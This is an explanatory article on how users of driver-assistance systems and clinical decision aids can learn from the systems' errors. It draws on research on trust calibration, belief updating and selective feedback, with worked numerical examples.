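# Designing driver assistance and decision support so that people learn from the system's errors

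## What users have to learn about a system that sometimes fails

Driver assistance systems take over part of driving, such as holding the lane or keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. Decision support software gives recommendations, scores or flags to a person who makes the decision, such as a doctor, lender or judge. Both kinds of system make mistakes that their users are expected to catch. Users rarely get a full account of when the system fails, and they learn much about its limits by using it, partly by seeing it make mistakes. Since the 1980s, researchers have asked why people rely on automation when it is wrong and reject it when it is right. Designers face the narrower question of how to build an imperfect system so that users notice, understand and learn from its errors, and how much doing so takes up users' attention or reduces acceptance, accuracy or safety.

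### Who watches and who decides

Two invented cases illustrate the problem. In the first, a driver on a country road switches on a system that controls steering and speed. It uses a camera to follow the painted lines at the edges of the lane. On one stretch, traffic has worn the paint away, so the camera loses the line and the car starts to wander. In the second, a radiologist reads chest X-rays with software that draws a box around anything it classes as suspicious. She sees the X-ray and the boxes together and writes the report herself. On some X-rays the software boxes a harmless shadow, and on a few it leaves a tumour unmarked.

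The radiologist decides every case, whatever the aid flags. In the car, the division of labour depends on the level of automation, on a scale maintained by the engineering standards body SAE. The lane-keeping car is at Level 2, partial driving automation, where the system steers and controls speed and the driver "must constantly supervise" it (SAE, 2021). According to the same chart, as printed in SAE Update (2022), the person is still driving even with feet off the pedals and hands off the steering. Some newer Level 2 systems permit hands-free driving on highways, but the driver must still watch the road.

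At Level 3, conditional driving automation, the system drives in set conditions while the driver looks elsewhere, but it may request a takeover. Czech law has allowed this since January 2026. Auto.cz's *Samočinně po městě už letos, slibuje Mercedes-Benz. Zatím však jen v Německu* (2026) explains that the driver may read but not sleep, because the car can require a takeover within a few seconds. According to an interview in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), a Level 3 vehicle has to manage every time-critical situation itself and only then hand over. However, the carmakers' association Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that in some cases, such as after a mechanical failure, the Level 3 feature may issue no request at all, and the driver must take over anyway.

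When lane markings wear away, a Level 2 driver has to notice and steer, whereas a Level 3 system has to detect that its operating conditions no longer hold and request a takeover early enough for the driver to respond.

Most drivers will meet the Level 2 version. *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in this year's 7 Series facelift, and that S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models. *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* (Jacobs) reports that the Mercedes system worked in the United States only on certain highway sections in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. Its successor is a Level 2 system that covers whole journeys, including city traffic. German regulators have approved it, according to *Mercedes-Benz becomes first carmaker to get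 regulatory approval* (2026), but the driver must still pay attention throughout. The driver has to supervise how the system handles turns, merges and traffic lights as well as lane-keeping, and it can fail differently at each.

### Trust, reliance and the mental model

*Trust in Automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004), provides the usual definitions of trust and reliance. Trust is the attitude of a user who expects the system to help reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the user stands to lose something. Reliance is what the user does. A driver relies on lane-keeping by leaving it on, and a radiologist relies on the aid by accepting a box it draws or by not searching a film it left unmarked. Reliance also depends on other things, such as workload, time pressure and the user's confidence in their own skill, so a driver who trusts the system may still be too busy to switch it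 on.

Overreliance means relying on the system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

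Researchers have no agreed definition of appropriate trust and often confuse it with appropriate reliance, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023). The review describes a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system. The information helped people judge the system's reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, report a similar difference between trust and reliance after errors, when participants' trust ratings fell more than their reliance did. This finding comes from a single experiment, the only one of the six studies in their review that deliberately exposed people to AI errors, so it is weak support for a general rule.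 Still, it is reason enough not to substitute a trust questionnaire for a record of what people did.

Users' attitudes and behaviour both depend on their mental model, the working idea they have of what the system does and when it fails. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe it as what lets an operator understand and predict the system's behaviour. Two radiologists may trust the aid equally but have quite different models of it. One may think it overlooks small things, while the other thinks it struggles with films taken in bed. Radiologists can use their model to decide where to look for the aid's errors only if it matches how the aid actually fails.

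### Right on average, wrong on the case

Trust calibration is the match between a user's trust and what the system can do. A user's trust can be right overall and still be badly wrong for individual cases. Suppose the X-ray aid is right on 900 of 1,000 films. It is right on 784 of the 800 films from the ordinary X-ray room (98%), but on only 116 of the 200 taken with a portable machine at the bedside (58%).

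A radiologist who believes the aid is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated overall, but she trusts it far too much on every bedside film and slightly too little on the rest. If she has time to reread 200 films carefully, she can expect to come across 20 of the aid's 100 errors by picking films at random, but she will come across 84 by picking the bedside films.

The error boundary is the condition that separates the cases a system gets right from those it gets wrong, which here is the use of a portable machine. The radiologist's trust also lacks what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the system's capability; her trust stays at 90% while the aid's accuracy ranges from 58% to 98%. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment, as when a driver trusts the car to keep its distance but not to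 hold the lane on a road with faded paint.

The numbers also show why more trust is the wrong design goal. If the radiologist's trust rose to 98%, it would match the system's accuracy on ordinary films but make the bedside films more dangerous than before. Lee and See advise, "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust", yet Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, find that some researchers still aim for maximum trust whatever the technology. Designers can also easily raise trust in ways unrelated to accuracy. In studies that Lee and See review, cool colours and a balanced layout induced trust in websites, and more realistic imagery made people rely more on a target-finding aid. Lee and See even suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes serve better than a more capable one that nobody can understand, though they leave the question open.

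### Misses, false alarms and silent failures

A miss is a failure to respond to something real, and a false alarm is a response to something that is not there. The X-ray aid misses when it leaves a tumour unmarked and raises a false alarm when it boxes a healthy rib. The lane-keeping system misses when its camera fails to pick up a faint line and raises a false alarm when it follows a strip of repair tar as though it were paint.

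A silent failure is an error that the system does not detect or announce. For example, the steering may follow a strip of tar while the dashboard still shows a green lane, so the driver can notice the mistake only by watching the road. When the camera loses the lane line and a chime sounds, the driver at least knows that something has happened.

When the X-ray aid draws no box, the radiologist gets no sign of whether the lungs are clear or the software missed something. A false alarm shows her the spot she needs to inspect. She therefore gets steady practice in judging how far to trust a box, but very little in judging how far to trust the absence of one. Lowering the threshold at which the software draws a box reduces misses but adds false alarms, which changes both the number of errors and which ones she can learn from.

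### From an error to a lesson

A user learns something useful from an error only if they notice it, attribute it to the right cause, and generalise it to the right conditions. Errors can be lost at each step, so the user may learn from only a few of them. A driver whose car loses track of the lane line ten times in a year might notice six of those events, trace three to the paint, and correctly learn from only one which roads to watch.

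People can learn from an error only if it occurs while they are using the system. Lee and See point out that people cannot observe automation that acts, such as a steering system, unless they rely on it. A driver who distrusts lane-keeping and leaves it off sees neither its failures nor its successes, so nothing corrects the distrust. A careful driver who takes the wheel whenever the lane markings look faint also doesn't find out whether the system would have failed. The radiologist can more easily learn from a system she distrusts, because its boxes appear whether she believes them or not. When errors are rare, both the driver and the radiologist have few chances to learn from them.

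A warning in the manual may not be enough to teach drivers a system's limits. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 drivers read the manual's section on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Trust climbed steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Limitations that the drivers had read about but never met on the road dropped out of their mental models. The study was small and used only one route, but its findings should concern designers who rely on the manual to explain the system's limits.

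Failures are harder to notice when the system usually works. In experiments that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to monitor automation detected almost all of its failures. Detection was worse when people had other tasks and the automation was highly reliable. This result held with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. In a flight simulation, giving the monitoring task back to the person for ten minutes substantially improved detection afterwards. The newsletter article *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* warns that in cars, too, supervisors start to over-trust the automation and react more slowly after it has worked well for a fairly short time.

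Users can miss the errors they need to learn from. On the country road, the car may wobble for half a second and settle when the lane markings return, while the driver is looking in the mirror. In the hospital, a radiologist who assumes an image is clear because the system drew no box skips the one check that could have exposed a miss. The Level 3 driver is allowed to look away from the road and do other things, and Walker and colleagues count such activities as a barrier to calibration because they keep the driver from seeing how the car behaves.

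Suppose the driver does notice the wobble but blames it on glare from the low late-afternoon sun. Fike and colleagues, drawing on research into how trust recovers after failures, note that users may attribute a failure to a passing outside factor rather than to the system, which slows any change in their reliance. Lee and See distinguish acute failures, which pass, like a fault that a mechanic repairs, from chronic failures, which are lasting deficiencies. The camera will fail on worn paint tomorrow as well, so a driver who blames the sun has mistaken a chronic failure for an acute one. The radiologist can make the same mistake by blaming a missed tumour on one blurred film when the aid does badly on every image from the portable machine.

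A driver who correctly attributes a failure to faded lines can still draw the wrong rule from it. She may conclude that the system fails only on that bend by the quarry, which is too narrow, or that it fails on all country roads, which is too broad and leads her to give up its help where the paint is fresh. Walker and colleagues argue for this reason that researchers should measure experience by the number of distinct situations a driver has met rather than by kilometres. A driver can make a thousand trips along a freshly painted motorway without learning how the system handles faded lines.

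Encouragingly, people seem able to live with a system's errors if they can learn when to expect them. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large, constant one, and that people kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. Operators of simulated plants also lost trust only in the controller that had failed, not in similar but independent ones. Designers therefore have reason to prefer systems that fail in a few recognisable conditions over systems with the same average accuracy whose failures look random.

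### Seconds on the road, months in the clinic

A driver experiences a system's error physically and has little time to correct it. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide has 85 centimetres to spare on each side. If it drifts sideways at half a metre per second, it crosses the line in 1.7 seconds, during which it travels about 42 metres at 90 km/h. In that time the driver has to see the drift, understand it and steer. But the feedback is immediate, so a driver who was looking knows that the car left its lane, even if the reason is unclear.

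The radiologist has minutes to decide, can look at the film again and can ask a colleague, and the danger falls on the patient. But she may never learn the outcome. If she sends home a patient with a tumour that the aid didn't mark, the patient might be diagnosed a year later at another hospital, where nobody has a reason to tell the radiologist. She is more likely to hear the result when a box drawn by the aid leads to further tests, so her feedback is skewed towards the cases that the aid flagged.

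*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) makes a related distinction between cooperation, where the user can follow or reject what the system offers, and delegation, where the system does the task largely by itself. Decision aids mostly involve cooperation and automated vehicles mostly involve delegation, but the paper adds that a passive user can turn cooperation into delegation. A radiologist who searches only inside the boxes has delegated her search without anyone deciding that she should. The survey covers 96 papers on matching trust to a system's abilities, and all of their studies took place online or in a laboratory. Those settings can imitate fairly well what happens within seconds in driving, but it is much harder to stage a diagnosis that arrives a year later or never.

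## How much can be learned from rare or unseen errors: the theory

A driver or radiologist can decide how far to rely on a system as a statistician would, by starting with a guess about how reliable it is and adjusting that guess after every case. Probability theory specifies how large each adjustment should be. It also implies that even a user with perfect attention and memory learns little when errors are rare or outcomes stay hidden.

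### How far one error should move a belief

Suppose a user guesses that a system is right with probability p0, and holds that guess as firmly as if it rested on S earlier cases. After c successes and f failures, the best estimate of the system's accuracy is

(S·p0 + c) / (S + c + f)

Statisticians call this beta-Bernoulli updating. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses it as a benchmark for the beliefs people report after they see an AI system succeed or fail. Where possible, S is calculated from what each person expects to believe after a single right or wrong answer. Someone who would barely change their mind has a large S. Real users often depart from the benchmark, and about two-thirds of the belief reports in that dataset did not change at all after feedback.

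A radiologist new to the X-ray aid might guess that it is right 90% of the time and give that guess the weight of 10 films. If the aid gets her first film wrong, her estimate should fall to 9/11, or about 82%. If it gets the film right, her estimate should rise only to 10/11, or about 91%. The error changes her estimate nine times as much because she expected a success. After 200 films, an error should lower an estimate of 90% by less than half a percentage point. A user who reacts strongly to an early error and only slightly to a late one may therefore be reasoning well.

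But a single tally can hide the error boundary. Suppose the radiologist finds out the truth about her first 50 films, and the aid was right on 39 of 40 ordinary films and 6 of 10 bedside films. If she keeps one tally, her estimate of the aid's accuracy is (9 + 45)/60, or 90%, which is where she began. If she keeps a separate tally for each type of film, both starting from the same guess, her estimates are 96% for ordinary films and 75% for bedside ones. She has learned a good deal from five errors, but only because she thought of sorting the films by machine. That would be easier to think of if the software printed the type of machine beside each result.

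### Two hundred clean encounters

When errors are rare, people have much less evidence for estimating how often they occur. Suppose a lane-keeping system fails once in 500 encounters, where an encounter is any stretch of road on which it might fail. The chance that a driver sees no failure in 200 encounters is (499/500)^200, or 67%. About 27% of drivers see one failure and 6% see two or more. No driver observes the true rate, since even one failure in 200 is 2.5 times that rate.

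A driver with a clean record of 200 can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the system fails in less than about 1.5% of encounters. At any higher rate, fewer than one driver in 20 would get that far without a failure. (A quick way to find the bound is to divide 3 by the number of clean encounters.)

A record of 200 encounters without a failure is evidence against a very bad system. If the system failed once in 50 encounters, fewer than 2% of drivers would have such a record. But the record barely distinguishes a good system from an excellent one. If the system failed once in 500 encounters, 67% of drivers would have a clean record, and if it failed once in 5,000, 96% would. A clean record therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the better system by only 1.4.

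These figures assume that the driver notices every failure. If she notices half of them, the chance that she sees none in 200 encounters rises to 82%. The figures also assume that the roads stay the same. A failure rate of one in 500 could mean that one stretch in 100 has worn paint and that the system fails on one in five of those. In 200 encounters the driver would meet about two worn stretches, and the system would probably handle both. If she then moves to a county that seldom repaints its roads, she can infer almost nothing from her clean record about how often the system will fail there.

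### When checking pays

Whether the driver should keep watching depends on the stakes as well as the failure rate. Checking pays when

chance of an error × cost of an unnoticed error > cost of checking

This assumes that a check catches the error. A check that catches only half of the errors is worth half as much.

Suppose a driver values her attention at 10 cents per encounter, and an unnoticed failure costs $5,000 on average, including the many that end harmlessly and the few that end in a head-on crash. Watching is then worthwhile as long as the system fails more than once in 50,000 encounters. At the true rate of one in 500, each check costs 10 cents and saves $10 on average, but a driver who has not yet seen a failure has no experience to suggest this.

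To establish from her own experience that the failure rate is below one in 50,000, the driver would need about 150,000 encounters without a failure. At 20 encounters a day, that would take about 20 years, and the kinds of road and the software would have to stay the same throughout. She should therefore keep watching the system even if she has never seen it fail, because few cars will last long enough for her to collect the evidence that would justify stopping.

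In the hospital, the radiologist can use the same rule to divide her time. The aid is wrong on 42% of bedside films and 2% of ordinary ones, so a careful second look at a bedside film is worthwhile at 1/21 of the stakes needed to justify one at an ordinary film.

People may not follow this rule when they check. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models people who judge claims with the help of an AI assistant. Drawing on earlier research on reliance, Trattner assumes that people check less when the assistant seems more reliable and when checking takes more effort, and check more when they are confident in their own judgement. The model leaves out how serious an unnoticed error would be. That is a reasonable simplification for practice exercises, but a driver who behaved this way would check no more on a mountain road than in an empty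 car park, other things being equal.

### Small samples and early exits

Experience can also lead people to take risks that they would refuse if they knew the odds. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between gambles. One choice was between losing 3 points for sure and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. This resembles the driver's choice between the small, constant effort of watching the road and the risk of looking away.

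Half of the students read the odds. The others could learn them only by clicking two unlabelled buttons, as often as they liked, before choosing one to play for real money. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the small sure loss, compared with 28% of those who clicked.

The students who clicked stopped after a median of 15 clicks, and across the six problems 78% saw the rare event less often than its true odds implied. In the problem with the big loss, all 12 students who had seen it less often than expected chose the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent clicks also carried more weight. The outcomes in the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of final choices, while those in the first half predicted 59%.

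Researchers disagree about whether small samples fully explain why people underweight rare events. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the data and ran a similar experiment with 46 students, whose estimates of the odds closely matched what they had seen. They argue that people judge their own experience accurately but have had too little of it. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error does not fully explain the effect.

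If the only problem is that drivers have seen too few failures, telling them about the failures they haven't seen should solve most of it. If drivers also give more weight to recent experience than to older experience, the effect of a warning at the dealership will wear off and they will need reminders. Hertwig and colleagues point out that a recency effect would make people underweight rare events even after a large number of cases, because a rare event is unlikely to have happened recently.

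Early failures lead to the opposite mistake, underreliance. Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. People repeat what has worked, so they drop an option that at first looks worse than it is and never learn how good it is. Suppose a lane-keeping system handles 95% of encounters, and a driver will use it as long as she believes it handles at least 85%. Like the radiologist, she starts with an estimate of 90%, weighted as if it came from 10 cases. A failure in any of her first three encounters takes her estimate below 85%, and she switches the system off for good.

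About 14% of drivers would have such a start. They would go on believing that the system handles 82% to 85% of encounters, and nothing would correct them. Drivers who began with too high an opinion of the system would keep using it and learn that they were wrong. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to people who use the disappointing option less often but don't abandon it.

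Learning more slowly from each failure would protect drivers against this mistake, but Denrell and March warn that people who give every option more chances also stay longer with the ones they should reject. A driver who learns this way could keep using a dangerous system for longer.

### The doctor who never finds out

A driver who gives up on a system stops collecting evidence about it. A doctor may collect evidence for years and still not learn whether a machine is better than she is, because she sees outcomes only for some patients. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) analyse this selective feedback mathematically, using biopsies as their example. The doctor gets the machine's advice and decides whether to take a biopsy. She learns whether the machine was right only if she takes one, and her opinion of the machine doesn't change if she sends the patient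 home.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have cancer, and the doctor takes a biopsy whenever she puts the chance of cancer at 10% or more. Her own reading is right for 85% of the patients with cancer and 85% of those without. The machine is either good, and right for 90% of each group, or poor, and right for 80%. With these figures, she does best by following the machine when she thinks it is more likely good than poor, and her own reading otherwise.

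After each biopsy, she multiplies her odds that the machine is good by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, if the machine was right, and by 0.1/0.2, or one half, if it was wrong. About six right verdicts make up for one wrong one.

Suppose the machine is good and she follows it. It flags 90 of the 100 cancers and 90 of the 900 healthy patients. She takes biopsies from these 180 people and finds that the machine was right half the time, far short of six right verdicts for each wrong one, so her opinion of it falls. The machine also correctly cleared 810 healthy patients, but this doesn't improve her opinion because nobody took biopsies from them.

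When her odds fall below even, she goes back to her own reading. She now takes biopsies from 220 patients, 85 with cancer and 135 without. The machine is right in 198 of these cases, or nine for each error, so her opinion of it recovers. She starts to follow it again and the cycle repeats. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that such a cycle never ends if the disease is rare enough, which in this example means that fewer than about 40% of patients are ill, given the accuracies assumed.

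If a disease is common, affecting more than about 60% of patients, the doctor may become permanently convinced that a poor machine is good. Most of the patients the machine flags are ill, and those it misses go home without a biopsy, so the doctor doesn't see the errors.

ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where de Véricourt and Gurkan are professors, stresses that missing feedback can lead a doctor to overrule a better machine even if the doctor does not distrust it. Distrust can also make things worse. In the model, a doctor who gives the machine's errors far too much weight can become certain that the machine is worse than they are, even when it is better.

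The doctor's one mistake is to ignore the patients she sends home. A poor machine would have flagged 260 people, 80 with cancer and 180 without, whereas this one flagged 180 in total. The shorter list is evidence that the machine is good. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who makes full use of such evidence eventually learns whether the machine is good, as does one who sees every outcome. Their doctor is idealised, because she faces only two possible kinds of machine and knows in advance how accurate each would be. In the model, selective feedback prevents learning only when the doctor also makes too little use of the evidence from patients she sends home. The model does not show how often both happen in hospitals.

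### Fewer failures, fewer lessons

Making a system more reliable is the obvious remedy when users fail to learn from its errors, but it also gives them fewer chances to learn. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to step in at the hardest moments with little recent practice. As automation becomes more reliable, the people supervising it also become less aware of what is happening and less able to take over, a related trade-off that Mica Endsley (2017) calls the automation conundrum.

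How much this matters depends on how quickly vigilance falls. Suppose a system fails 20 times in 10,000 encounters, and the driver catches 19 of those failures and misses one. Engineers then make the system ten times as reliable, so that it fails only twice in 10,000 encounters. If the driver has relaxed and now catches only one of the two, she still misses one, and the improvement has not made her any safer. She also has only one caught failure to learn from instead of 19.

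The paradox does not hold if the driver was already missing more than one failure in ten. A tenfold improvement in reliability must then reduce the number of uncaught failures, even if she misses every one that remains. Greater reliability is therefore likely to help an inattentive driver, although it may not make a vigilant one safer.

Trattner describes an "accuracy paradox" in how well people keep their skills. Users of an assistant that is always right have little reason to check it, so they may learn less about judging for themselves than users of an assistant they know to be fallible. Trattner's model predicts that this difference disappears when the task itself forces people to check. The support comes from simulations, which can show what follows from the model's assumptions but cannot confirm that the assumptions are true.

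Decision support can create a similar trade-off through the information it selects. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) models an algorithm that chooses which features of a case a person should consider. Choosing features the person already knows how to use may improve decisions today, but it may also leave the person's wrong beliefs uncorrected and make later decisions worse. The best choice depends on how efficiently the person learns and how heavily the designer weighs future losses.

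### What a designer can supply

Seeing every outcome would solve the doctor's problem. Nobody can justify a biopsy for every healthy patient, but a hospital could check the patients she sent home against later cancer records and show her the results. A simpler step would be to report how many patients the machine flags per 1,000, alongside the numbers expected from a good machine and a poor one. For drivers who have switched lane-keeping off, the car could run the software in the background and show afterwards where it would have held the lane. That would give drivers evidence before they had to rely on the system, although the car would have to estimate correctly what would have happened.

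A designer can also state the error rate, but users may not give the figure enough weight. Trattner treats a stated rate as the starting guess in the updating formula. Suppose the maker truthfully tells drivers that the system fails once in 500 encounters, and a driver gives this figure as much weight as 20 encounters of her own. After 200 encounters without a failure, she will expect one failure in 5,500. If she gives the figure as much weight as 2,000 encounters, she will expect about one in 550. The maker should therefore say how much testing the figure is based on, and repeat it. The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, so after a major software update both the driver's record and the maker's figure deserve less weight.

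An uncertainty display could help users choose which cases to check, which an average failure rate cannot do. Suppose a light comes on in 5% of encounters and those encounters include 80% of the failures. The system then fails about once in 31 encounters when the light is on and about once in 2,400 when it is off. Someone with little at stake could reasonably check only when the light is on. The driver in the earlier example, for whom watching is worthwhile even if the system fails only once in 50,000 encounters, has to keep watching whether the light is on or off. She can use the light only to decide when to take extra care, and she may still learn to ignore it, because nothing goes wrong in 97% of the encounters when it is on.

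In an hour of training, a driver can experience failures that she might not meet on the road for years. But if she adds five staged failures to 200 encounters without a failure and treats them as ordinary experience, she will estimate a failure rate of about 2.4% (5 in 205), roughly 12 times the true rate. Trainers should use staged failures to teach the conditions in which the system fails, and tell drivers separately how often it fails.

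## Experiments on how people revise their view after an AI error

An ideal learner gives a case from last month the same weight as one from a minute ago. To measure how far people depart from this, experimenters let them watch an AI system succeed and fail, ask what they think of it after each case, and compare their answers with its true accuracy. These experiments can isolate the effect of a single error, but they compress months of use into minutes, and participants who misjudge the system usually lose only a small bonus.

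### The latest outcome counts most

Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) asked students in Western Australia to classify ships with help from an automated adviser. For each ship, a student picked one of six types, saw the adviser's recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. The screen then showed the right answer, and the student estimated the chance that the adviser would be right about the next ship. The adviser's accuracy changed without warning. In one condition, it was right about 95% of 40 ships, then 55% of the next 40, and kept alternating. In another, its accuracy dropped from 90% to 30% for 40 ships and then recovered.

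On average, the students' estimates followed the adviser's accuracy up and down, but they lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The most recent outcome had a large effect on each estimate.

A later analysis took 240 of these students, spread over eight conditions, and fitted several models of learning to each student's run of estimates. A Bayesian tally that counts old and new cases equally did badly. A much better description was the delta rule, in which a person moves their estimate part of the way towards whatever has just happened:

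new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the outcome. Suppose a radiologist thinks the X-ray aid is right 90% of the time and has a learning rate of 0.2. One error lowers her estimate to 72%, and the aid must then be right five times in a row to bring it back above 90%. If she had instead averaged 40 past cases, the same error would have lowered her estimate to 88%.

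A high learning rate also makes people forget earlier outcomes. At 0.2, the last ten outcomes make up 89% of the estimate. If 20 successes follow the error, the radiologist's estimate reaches 99.7%, well above what it was before the error. Such runs are common on ordinary films, where the aid is right 98% of the time. So a user can underestimate a system just after an error and overestimate it a day later.

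The best-fitting model was a delta rule with two speeds, in which the person keeps a slow and a fast estimate of the adviser's accuracy. Normally they go by the slow one, but when the two differ by more than a threshold, they infer that something has changed and switch to the fast one. Say both estimates start at 0.90, the learning rates are 0.05 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.2. After an error, the slow estimate is 0.86 and the fast one 0.54, so the person answers 54%. If the next case goes well, the fast estimate climbs to 0.72, the gap falls below 0.2, and the person answers 86%. If the next case is another error, the answer is 32%. Students reacted sharply to the latest outcome while also keeping track of the adviser's longer record, a pattern that a model with a single learning rate could not capture.

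The two-speed rule fitted best in seven of the eight conditions and second best in the other, but it did not describe how every student learned. Among students whose answers were clearly fitted best by one model, that model was a delta rule of either kind for 26% to 61%, depending on the condition. For 7% to 47%, a constant estimate fitted best, as if they had learned nothing or had stopped trying.

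Giving recent cases more weight is sensible when a system's accuracy may have changed, for example after a software update or when fog comes down. The adviser's accuracy changed in seven of the eight conditions. But the two-speed rule also fit best in the condition where accuracy stayed at 75%, so people seem to learn this way even when nothing is changing, although the students in that condition had no way of knowing that. The adviser's errors were also unrelated to any feature of the ships, so there was no error boundary to find. The experiments therefore show how people track an overall rate, but very little about how they would learn that an aid does badly on, say, bedside films.

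### Learning what a stated confidence is worth

Many systems state how confident they are in each answer, and people can use errors to learn what the stated confidence means. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people recruited online. On each of 50 trials, a participant watched coloured dots move for one second, then read the AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in every condition, and a perfect observer could have judged its claims correctly on 97% of trials.

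Each participant met one of four versions of the AI:

| Version | Best rule for the participant | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept above 50% confidence | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People who were given the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten. They did not come to distrust all its answers, since by the end they also accepted 92% of its right ones.

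To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers used a model with two quantities. If c is the confidence that the AI states and v is the chance of being right that the person reads into it, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The expression log(c / (1 − c)) is the log-odds of c, which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. The person's baseline trust, b, raises or lowers v at every level of confidence. Their sensitivity, w, determines how much v changes with the AI's stated confidence. If w is zero, the person ignores the stated confidence, and if w is negative, they trust the AI less when it states higher confidence. The average participant began with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69, so they expected the AI to be right about 65% of the time when it stated 50% confidence, and 89% of the time when it stated 90%.

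After each trial, the model updates baseline trust and sensitivity by a delta rule. The surprise is the outcome (1 or 0) minus v. Baseline trust changes by a learning rate times the surprise, and sensitivity changes by its own learning rate times the surprise times the log-odds of c. An error at 50% confidence doesn't change sensitivity, because the log-odds are zero. An error at 90% lowers both, so it mostly affects how people read confident answers. With learning rates of 0.1, one such error would lower the average beginner's reading of "90%" from 89% to 83%, but their reading of "50%" by only about two points.

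By the end, participants with the overconfident AI had lowered their baseline trust to −1.9, so they read a stated confidence of 50% as about a 13% chance of being right. Those with the underconfident AI had raised theirs to 2.5 and read the same 50% as about 92%. The fitted learning rates also depended on the outcome. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust changed more after errors (0.46) than after successes (0.29), while with the underconfident AI it changed more after successes (0.51) than after errors (0.14). People seem to have learned most from the outcomes that showed whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. These rates come from a model that matched 75% of people's decisions, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact values.

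In the group with the reversed AI, 44% of people were non-learners, which Li and Steyvers defined as judging no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. In each of the other groups, less than 15% were. The non-learners' sensitivity to the AI's confidence ended at almost exactly zero. They had apparently noticed that high confidence didn't mean the AI was likely to be right, but within 50 trials they did not discover that it meant the AI was likely to be wrong. This suggests that users may adjust to a confidence score that is consistently too high or too low. If the score is reversed for some kinds of case, for example because the X-ray aid is most confident on the bedside films it reads worst, experience may only teach them to ignore it.

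These conditions were close to ideal for learning. Every participant found out the correct answer within moments, and because the AI was wrong half of the time, they saw around 25 errors in a session that typically lasted nine minutes. A driver whose lane-keeping fails once in 500 encounters would need 12,500 encounters to see as many. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when people find out the correct answer late or never. They also note that participants could not judge the dots for themselves, whereas a radiologist can look at the film and catch some errors without waiting for the outcome.

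### Reported beliefs that stay put

The ship and dot experiments suggest that people respond readily to errors, but the data that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed seem at first to contradict this. The data cover 240 people who used an AI system for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After they learned whether the AI had been right, 67.3% of their reported beliefs did not change, and another 9% changed by less than five percentage points.

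People may have learned something even when the estimate they report stays the same. For example, a user might think the AI is right 80% of the time, hold that view as firmly as if it came from ten cases, and round her answers to the nearest 10%. A success should raise her belief to 82%, so she still answers 80%. A failure should lower it to 73%, so she answers 70%. She has updated correctly in both cases, but her answer changes only after the failure. People may also have left their answers unchanged because they were tired of moving a slider 30 times.

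Across all reports, including those that did not change, the changes were about half as large as the Bayesian benchmark implied (a slope of 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match). Among only the reports that changed, the slope was 0.95. Selecting these reports also tends to select large changes, so Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people update almost ideally whenever they update.

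Some people do seem to have failed to learn. Participants who never changed their answer began about as far from the AI's true accuracy as everyone else, with an average gap of roughly 30 percentage points. By the end of a task, the others had narrowed their gap to 21 points, while theirs remained the same. Both groups had seen equally surprising outcomes. AI literacy and general trust in automation did not help explain who never changed their answer, so a designer could not easily identify these people in advance.

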